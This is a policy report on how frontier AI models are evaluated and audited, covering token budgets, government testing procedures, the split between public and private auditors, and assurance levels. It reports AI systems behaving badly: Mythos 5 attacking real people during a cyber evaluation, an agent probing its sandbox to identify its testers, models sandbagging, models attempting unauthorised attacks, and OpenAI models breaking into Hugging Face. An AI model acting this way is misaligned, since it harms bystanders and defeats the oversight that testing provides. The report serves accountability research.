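The United States did not take part in the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who controls shared evaluations, found that the network had published no later exercise. The network has since turned to written guidance. NAAIMES advises evaluators to always use the same scoring rules when comparing models, but to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do.

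That guide covers only automated tests with existing question sets. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendencies, as well as the interpretation of results, so it does not cover most of the Mythos Preview evaluation. The network's members also agree that evaluators should test both complete systems, such as the hospital's assistant, and the models inside them. The AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that the members had not settled how to do this.

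### Short time and restricted access

The reading scores show why time matters. Testers need it to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, which specialists call elicitation, and to read transcripts and repeat runs that went wrong. A team with only days will probably rely on old tasks and default settings, and may underestimate the model.

METR's recent assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how a short test can depend on the developer. METR based its conclusions mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days. This is a reasonable way to use a short period, but the conclusions can be no more reliable than the company's information.

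More time does not solve the problems that restricted access causes. If testers cannot see a model's reasoning, they may be unable to tell whether it failed a task on purpose. They may also miss what a later checkpoint can do if they see only an early one, as the two tests of Mythos Preview showed.

### The computing budget

A test can also understate what a model can do if it allows the model too few tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A broader study followed in July.

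AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a test that involves taking over a computer network, with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million, the limit in the institutes' network's July 2025 cyber tests, would have concluded that no model could complete it.

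The effect is clearest in a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Evaluators measure a task's length by estimating how long it would take a skilled human. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The computing budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Newer models make better use of extra computing than older ones, so the gap between them widens as the budget grows. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget. A government that relied only on the lower-budget tests would overestimate how much time it had to prepare.

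AISI explains this with a rough power law. The number of tokens a model needs for a task is proportional to the time a person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If one task takes a person twice as long as another, the model needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, including long attacks on whole networks.

More computing improves scores on some tests but not on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. The hospital could probably test its assistant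 with a small budget, but an institute looking for cyber risks needs a larger one.

In the July 2025 joint exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, which seems to contradict the finding. However, the exercise used two open models. One tended to give up early, and the other tended to use its extra tokens badly. The network warned in its account that more capable models might respond differently, and AISI's later results suggest that they do.

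In AISI's cyber tests, the model received feedback on whether it had solved a task, so it could keep trying after a wrong answer. This may overstate the model's ability, but the feedback is somewhat realistic, since a real attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked.

In the April test, Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's large budget of 100 million tokens, so its score on The Last Ones is a minimum. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result. It has also released a tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the tokens saved where results are still uncertain. Such savings matter even more for institutes that have less money than the British one.

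### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox to see how much it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, or may deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which is known as sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A successful attack still proves that the model has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test, but a failed attack or a refusal is harder to interpret.

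In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, a model called Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the task.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

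The paper therefore advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it believes the situation is simulated. This seems right. If evaluators dismissed every attack that came with such a remark, they would excuse almost anything a model did while wrongly believing it was in a test, and the July incident shows that a model can be wrong about this.

The incident also makes pre-release testing look riskier. An institute that gives a capable model hacking tools and tells it to attack has to make sure the sandbox contains it. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations, and in October it said that work remained.

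### The American procedure

In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a procedure for testing models before release (White House, 2026). President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026.

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
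2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to strengthen their defences.

The order expressly bars using this voluntary procedure to create a compulsory licence. The 30 days come before a limited release to partners, so the public release may come considerably later. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

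The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall below the threshold. The US centre might catch such a model through its own agreements with developers, but the order gives the centre no leading role and lists its parent body, NIST, only among those to be consulted. The NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, which is open to criticism.

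Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some officials thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. The same reporting cast doubt on whether the centre could still publish its findings. In July, however, AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it had carried out jointly with the centre.

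The White House went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. It planned to show the details only to those taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported the same and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that had reviewed it.

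It makes sense to keep a hacking benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on it and the tasks might help attackers. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the rest of the framework, such as deadlines or how a company can dispute a decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond and that developers have little scope to challenge a finding that a model is covered.

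The government can also influence a release without using the procedure. In late June, before the framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model at first only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff about plans for a limited release.

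### Seventeen days without access

In September the White House used the same kind of informal influence against the UK institute. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the White House made it because it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and because the developers are "American companies".

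On 11 October, 17 days later, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's account that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report.

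The 17 days are the gap between two newspaper reports, and the institute had lost access to at least one model earlier. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had withheld the model by 9 September, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. METR, a private American group, had tested the model and published its assessment on 1 September, but the British government's specialists could not test it.

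Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico described a request. Either way, Anthropic appears to have complied. The institute's large budget and experienced staff made no difference, because a developer that is free to refuse may listen to its own government first. The institute lost the chance to find problems that the developer could fix before launch, but it could still publish work on other models. On 28 September it reported how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations.

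The reversal restored the earlier arrangement but did not make it more secure. Britain could legally require companies that sell models there to provide access, but it would have to enforce that law against American companies over the White House's objections.

### How a test differs from an audit

AISI reported that Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. It compared this with earlier models' results and drew a conclusion about which networks were at risk. It did not check the result against a rule about how much hacking ability is acceptable, so the test had no pass or fail result.

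An audit would need such a rule. An auditor might also use contracts, access records and staff interviews to check Anthropic's statement that only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. Capture-the-flag testing could not verify this. An auditor would also have to verify figures, such as the 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic gave METR, before relying on them.

The American procedure is closer to an audit in that it has a threshold and ends in a formal decision. But the decision only classifies the model by its cyber abilities. It does not cover how the company behaves, and the public cannot see the criterion.

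A good test can still be evidence in an audit if someone matches the version tested to the version being audited. AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one completed a range that the earlier one had not. Someone has to check the developer's release records to know which result applies to the model customers are using.

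## Which audits government should do itself and which it can leave to private firms

A private firm could easily check a developer's release records, but most governments would hesitate to let it test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Stein and colleagues studied who audits what in other high-risk industries to work out how to divide such jobs. They concluded that public bodies should run the most dangerous tests of frontier models and leave much of the rest to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the work under public supervision.

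### How nine industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues chose industries that governments class as critical infrastructure and in which firms file many patents, because frontier AI is also important and fast-changing. Eight of the nine regimes are American, and the ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

The researchers divide an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In a question-and-answer test of an AI model, someone chooses or writes the questions, someone runs the model on them, and someone decides whether the scores call for more tests or for changes to the model. One organisation can do all three steps, or several can share them.

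Four types of auditor could carry out a step of an audit. A public body is usually the most independent, and it can keep secrets and demand evidence, but it cannot expand quickly. A private firm that the audited company chooses and pays can expand faster, but it may be lenient in the hope of more work. The company's own staff know the product best but are the least independent. Private auditors appointed by a public body should avoid some of these problems, although Stein and colleagues note that many still have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work.

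How much independence an audit needs depends on what the researchers call its criticality. They measure this in four ways, using rough substitutes where they could not get direct data:

- Harm to outsiders means the damage an accident could do to people with no part in the business. The researchers took the impact and likelihood of a relevant accident from the UK's National Risk Register.
- Uncertainty means how poorly people understand the risk. Their substitute was the length of the international standards for the industry and the share of those standards still in development.
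- Cost of verification means how hard it is to establish that a company follows the rules. They had no data on the price of audits, so they rated how intrusive the checks are, from desk calculations to trials in real use.
- Sensitivity of information means the harm that could follow if audit material fell into the wrong hands. They rated it by how strictly government rules restrict access.

The table shows their ratings, with the regimes ordered by how much the government does. The average counts low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

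| Regime | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity | Average | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | 2.5 | All three steps |
| Civil aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2.5 | All three steps |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | 2.25 | All three steps |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1.75 | All three steps, though outsiders collect much of the evidence |
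| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | 1.75 | Two of the three steps |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | 2.0 | Develops the rules |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | 1.75 | Develops the rules |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 1.5 | Develops the rules |
| Credit ratings of securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 1.5 | Develops the rules |

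Governments do the most auditing themselves where criticality is highest and the least where it is lowest, but the pattern is less consistent in the middle of the table. For example, the failure of a national power grid would be a catastrophe, yet the American government leaves most grid cybersecurity auditing to others.

Some of the ratings are also doubtful. Stein and colleagues rate radio devices high for sensitivity because of export controls, but their explanation refers to aircraft electronics, and elsewhere in the paper they treat information about radio devices as less sensitive. A low rating would lower the average for radio devices to 1.25 and strengthen the overall pattern.

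Besides criticality, the number of firms in an industry influences how much of the auditing governments do themselves. They tend to do more where there are a few large firms, because there are fewer audits to carry out. An agency can inspect every nuclear plant in the country, for example, but there are too many new types of radio device for it to test them all.

### Choosing an auditor

Stein and colleagues turn these findings into a three-step procedure. The first step is to assess criticality. If it is high, the auditor should be a public body or someone that a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standard. The second step is to assess efficiency, meaning who has or could acquire the staff, skills and access for the work, and how many audits there will be. The third step is to choose the type of auditor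 that suits both assessments.

A public body, or auditors it appoints, needs to test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The possible harm to outsiders is enormous, and uncertainty is high because there is no agreed standard test. Verification is expensive because biologists have to work with the model for weeks and may need more than black-box access. The results are sensitive because a successful test shows a way to misuse the model. The questions are sensitive too, because if they leaked they could end up in the training data of later models.

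It is also efficient for government to run these tests itself. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so there will be few tests, and a public body can handle them even if it hires slowly. It is more likely than a private firm to have people with security clearances, but it may lack machine-learning engineers. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, government-appointed outside experts, and senior staff from the developer. The developer could help write the test and run the model, while the public body would judge the results.

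By contrast, a private firm can audit the same company's information security well if a public body accredits the firm and can punish bad work. The auditor tries to break into the company's systems, looks for known weaknesses and tests how staff respond to an attack, none of which requires access to the model. Security firms have done this for other industries for years, and published standards cover much of the work. Stein and colleagues estimate that two to five people could collect the evidence in a month, with one to three more to judge it.

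The answer changes if the auditor has to establish whether the company could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, because a list of the company's unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to that service. Stein and colleagues make an exception for "certain kinds of security audits" but do not say exactly which. A private firm could sensibly check the company against ordinary security standards, while government specialists, who know more about foreign attackers, test the protection of the weights.

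The researchers would also leave two types of audit mainly to private firms. One is the governance audit, which examines how a company manages risk and who is responsible for what. The other is the simpler kind of black-box test, in which an auditor runs a model on a standard set of questions. Neither usually involves information that would endanger the public if it leaked.

All of this assumes that frontier AI is as dangerous as the biological example suggests, and Stein and colleagues are unsure that it is. When they average all seven measures, which also include market concentration, scarcity of skills and public concern, advanced AI scores from 1.7 to 2.86, compared with 1.86 for defence contractors and 2.66 for nuclear plants. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are modest could therefore follow the same procedure and conclude that private firms should do nearly all the auditing.

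### How many people a public body would need

Using two methods, Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of audit staff if AI proves highly critical.

They used budget and workforce documents to estimate how many people at each American regulator work on audits, then divided that number by the revenue of the industry it regulates. Where the documents did not separate staff by task, they usually assumed that staff were split equally among tasks. They then scaled the result to a $25 billion AI industry, their figure for the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

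| Regime | Estimated audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Civil aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

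These figures depend heavily on how the industry is defined. The aviation figure is based on revenue from commercial aircraft, about $63 billion. The nuclear figure is based only on spending on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, estimated at $0.36 billion, so scaling turned a few dozen staff into more than a thousand. The definition also makes the grid regulator appear to need more staff after scaling than the medical regulator, even though the grid regulator leaves most auditing to others and the medical regulator is involved in every step.

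The other method was to ask eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit groups how much effort it would take to audit one model. They estimated that, if criticality is high, expert testing for dangerous knowledge would take a month of work by 10 to 100 people. They gave the same estimate for each of three other jobs: drawing out a model's hidden abilities and tendencies, studying how people interact with it, and assessing its effects on society.

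Together, these four jobs take between 40 and 400 months of work per model. If six developers each released two major models a year, a public body doing all four would need between 40 and 400 full-time staff. This range is very wide, but it overlaps with only two of the scaled estimates from existing regulators, those for power grids and medical devices. The estimates for nuclear plants and aircraft are higher, and the other three are lower.

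The British institute has over 100 technical staff and could already do much of this work. The US centre could not, because its budget is $10 million. Even if it spent all of that on 200 auditors, it could pay each at most $50,000, and Stein and colleagues found that a deep-learning engineer earned at least $150,000 in 2024.

Stein and colleagues call their staffing figures rough approximations and acknowledge that the size of an industry may not match the number of audits it needs. They also acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that their study describes who carries out audits but does not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions of the industry. If an industry has settled on a bad arrangement, they would still recommend copying it under this method.

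### The case for mainly private auditing

Brundage and colleagues accept that governments can test models, and they credit the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers then fixed. But they doubt that governments can take the main responsibility for auditing frontier companies. Auditors need specialist knowledge and continuing access to a company's internal processes and data, and the models and their risks keep changing. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to move as fast as the companies.

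Another concern is that government audits could concentrate power. Governments will already make the rules for AI, enforce them and set national security policy. Private auditors would add people with different incentives, who may notice different things. An auditor that works with several companies can also spread good practice from one to another.

The case of Mythos 5.1 supports part of this argument, because METR could test the model before its release and the British institute could not.

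Brundage and colleagues want the government to set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and penalise negligent work. Financial auditing already works roughly like this. They also point to product testing, where demand from buyers and regulators created a large private industry. The safety mark of one testing organisation, UL, appears on 22 billion products a year.

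Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or other products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain work from the system the paper proposes, but their experience also makes them worth listening to on what audits involve.

Each of the practical objections has a good reply. A lack of expertise is a problem for supervision as well as for auditing, because a supervisor who does not understand the work cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that a body without independent technical expertise can become a "rubber stamp". With private auditing, a government would need fewer specialists, but it would still need some of the best.

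Government's capacity to do audits is less of a problem than it seems, because few companies develop frontier models. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies have often built the skills they needed while competing with private employers for staff. The British institute has done this in about three years.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. Stein and colleagues concede that public bodies cannot expand as quickly as a private market, and suggest that these bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on at short notice. This would help with a sudden rush of new models, but not much if the government took months to approve a new testing method.

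Financial auditing is also a mixed precedent. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI auditors would also have only a few large clients, so the success of a private system would depend heavily on how auditors are chosen and paid.

The two papers share a co-author, Robert Trager, and make similar proposals. Both would use private firms for routine audits and have the government supervise. They differ mainly over the most dangerous tests. Brundage and colleagues include biological weapons among the risks that private auditors should cover, and suggest protecting secrets by showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises. That could work for trade secrets, but a government has stronger reasons to limit how many people have access to knowledge about weapons,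 and its own specialists may already have the necessary clearance.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues rank aviation second only to nuclear cybersecurity for government involvement. Even so, American aircraft manufacturers did most of the certification work on their own aircraft.

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate this work to qualified people, including a manufacturer's employees, who examine designs on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Delegation is attractive because these employees know the aircraft well and the FAA has limited staff. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

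Delegation was meant to leave well-understood, low-risk designs to manufacturers so that the FAA could concentrate on new or critical ones. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the aircraft to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the parts itself, a figure that counts parts rather than certification tasks.

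The aircraft's new features included MCAS, software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's employees had known about some of the dangers for years. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. The committee found that four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but it found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

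In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2015 one of these representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the FAA did not hear about them.

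Some of these employees were in a difficult position. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Those who kept quiet often broke no rule, because nothing required them to pass on what they knew.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but a later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports much of what they found about delegation. The inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure its members were independent enough, and also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

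Understaffing was part of the problem. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and the inspector general found that its engineers struggled to combine certification with oversight. This also casts doubt on the staffing estimate that Stein and colleagues took from aviation. They put the FAA's audit staff at about 1,800, but that total is little help if too few of them examine the most important manufacturer.

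More staff would not have solved all of the FAA's problems. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX. In a draft survey from 2020, 49 per cent of the FAA safety employees who replied did not believe that the agency would address safety concerns.

Companies can also influence tests that the government runs itself. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, failed. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests.

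### What this means for auditing AI

Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a reason to use outside auditors. That is fair, because Boeing's representatives were much more like an AI company's internal testing team than an independent audit firm. The case is less encouraging for the other half of their proposal. The FAA was a supervisor with legal power, decades of experience and the final say over whether the aircraft could fly, but it still did not understand a critical part of the design.

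The case also exposes a gap in the procedure that Stein and colleagues propose. The first step is to judge how critical a system is, but the company may control the information needed to do so. Boeing played down MCAS, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classified it as critical to safety. An AI developer could similarly describe a much more capable model as a minor update. An institute would need to examine the model, or at least the developer's own test results, before deciding how closely anyone should audit it.

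Keeping the last of the three steps, judging the evidence, is also not enough if the company decides what evidence the public body sees. The FAA formally judged whether the 737 MAX met the rules, but nobody had told it about the simulator test. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was open to the same problem because it relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The auditor should be able to choose what to examine and to repeat some of the company's tests.

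After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that limits manufacturers' certification of their own safety-critical systems and strengthens protection for whistleblowers. Governments could apply similar rules to AI before an accident happens. They could allow only public bodies or government-appointed auditors to test models for extreme risks, such as biological weapons. They could also require private auditors, and any developer's staff who carry out official checks, to report serious concerns directly to the government, even when a model meets every written rule.

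Someone in government would then have to read those reports and recognise the important ones. Forty-seven people were too few to do this for one aircraft manufacturer, and Japan's institute had about half that number in 2024.

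## What an audit of an AI company covers and how much confidence it gives

An audit of an AI company examines how its managers run it as well as what its models can do. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. A test of the models might have shown that they were good at hacking, but an auditor would have needed the emails or interviews with staff to learn about the ignored concerns and the rushed testing.

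### What a test of one model misses

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company.

A developer has many versions of its models at once: the public product, research versions, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools that often have broader permissions than anything on sale. An auditor who examines only the best-known chatbot may miss a riskier system that only the developer's staff use.

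A system can also change without anyone retraining the model inside it. The developer might connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' questions to a cheaper model. The hospital's assistant could then behave differently from one week to the next.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software links many of its actions together over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

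A company that protects its public product well may still protect its trade secrets badly. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run the model without any of the safeguards an auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

They therefore want the lead auditor to examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal a training run it did not mention. Evidence about management, such as who wrote a safety document and what incentives they had, helps the auditor judge how far to trust everything else.

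### The risks, the access and the expiry date

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that deletes critical files
- information security, including the theft of weights or customers' data
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

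In each category, the auditor measures the company against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry.

The last category goes furthest beyond existing rules. According to the paper, the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not cover it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers it only in part.

To test their list, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The list missed only incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very serious harm. This supports the list to some extent, but a public database is unlikely to include many thefts of secrets or failures inside companies. The paper also deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

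One missed penicillin allergy would probably be too small for such an audit. But if a model that hundreds of hospitals use tended to drop details from long records, the audit would cover that under unintended behaviour.

An auditor cannot investigate all this from public documents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, and to test versions of a model with the safeguards removed. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

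Companies reasonably worry about leaks, so one proposal would let only part of an audit team read the most sensitive documents. The testing environment also has to hide the auditor's tests from the company, which could otherwise prepare its models for the next audit. Anthropic and the British institute have tried out a technical system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

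Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors specify the model version, safety settings and form of release to which each conclusion applies. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level of confidence until the auditor reassessed it. Auditors might review management once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happened, and use automated tools to monitor the live product continuously.

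Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but nobody has agreed on any for AI. If the threshold is too low, the audit's conclusion will lapse with every minor update, but if it is too high, the hospital could be relying on an audit of a system that has since changed substantially.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The cost estimates are very rough.

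| Level | Length of the work | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
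| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

Suppose a company claims that the safeguards on its chatbot block requests for help with making a biological weapon.

At **AAL-1**, the auditor studies one system for a limited time and can query several versions of the model, read their written reasoning, and switch some filters on and off. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements, and the auditor interviews a few key people.

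To check the weapons claim, the auditor would ask the chatbot its own private set of dangerous questions and try to get round the refusals. If every attempt failed, the auditor could report that it had found no way past the safeguards in, for example, three weeks of testing. It would have to take the company's word that customers get the version it tested and that staff follow the written procedures. It could also miss a weakness that takes more skill or time to find.

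At **AAL-2**, the auditor now gathers most of the evidence itself. It has gray-box access and can remove every safeguard. It also sees samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and the company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). It interviews staff in several departments to learn whether they make decisions as the policies describe.

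For the weapons claim, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests to check whether it had published only the favorable ones. Testing the model without safeguards would show how much harm the safeguards prevented. The auditor would also compare the statistical signature of the tested model with that of the model customers use. It would still have to assume that the parts it sampled were typical and that nobody was actively deceiving it. If the sample left out a version that one large customer used with the weapons filter turned off, the auditor would not know about it.

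At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system, process or decision, has white-box access to all models, and reads internal messages about safety. Automated tools monitor the models and the company's use of computing power. The auditor should therefore find the customer who has no filter, and should soon notice if the company relaxes a filter for everyone else. The auditor still has to trust that the monitoring equipment works, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that at least one of the several audit firms is honest and competent. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit.

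**AAL-4.** The auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of resources to do it. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, check logs that reveal any alteration, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The audit could rule out a hidden copy of the model running without safeguards, but it could still miss an evasion method nobody had thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms treaty verification and suggest that a US-China agreement on AI might need it.

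The level of assurance describes how confident an auditor can be in the findings, not how safe the system is. An auditor could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Even an AAL-4 audit that found a company's safeguards exactly as described would not guarantee that they would withstand every future attack. The British institute's automated jailbreaks worked against the best-defended systems, which could happen even if the companies had described their safeguards accurately.

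Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a METR review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's brief assessment of Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, seems to be at about the same level. The hospital could not learn from it whether the company follows its own rules when no one is checking.

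### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

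Under the text of Illinois's AI safety Act, the audit covers only Section 10, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations. Section 10 requires a company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to publish a report with each new model, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. It also bans false statements about these matters. The audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in Section 15, but the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

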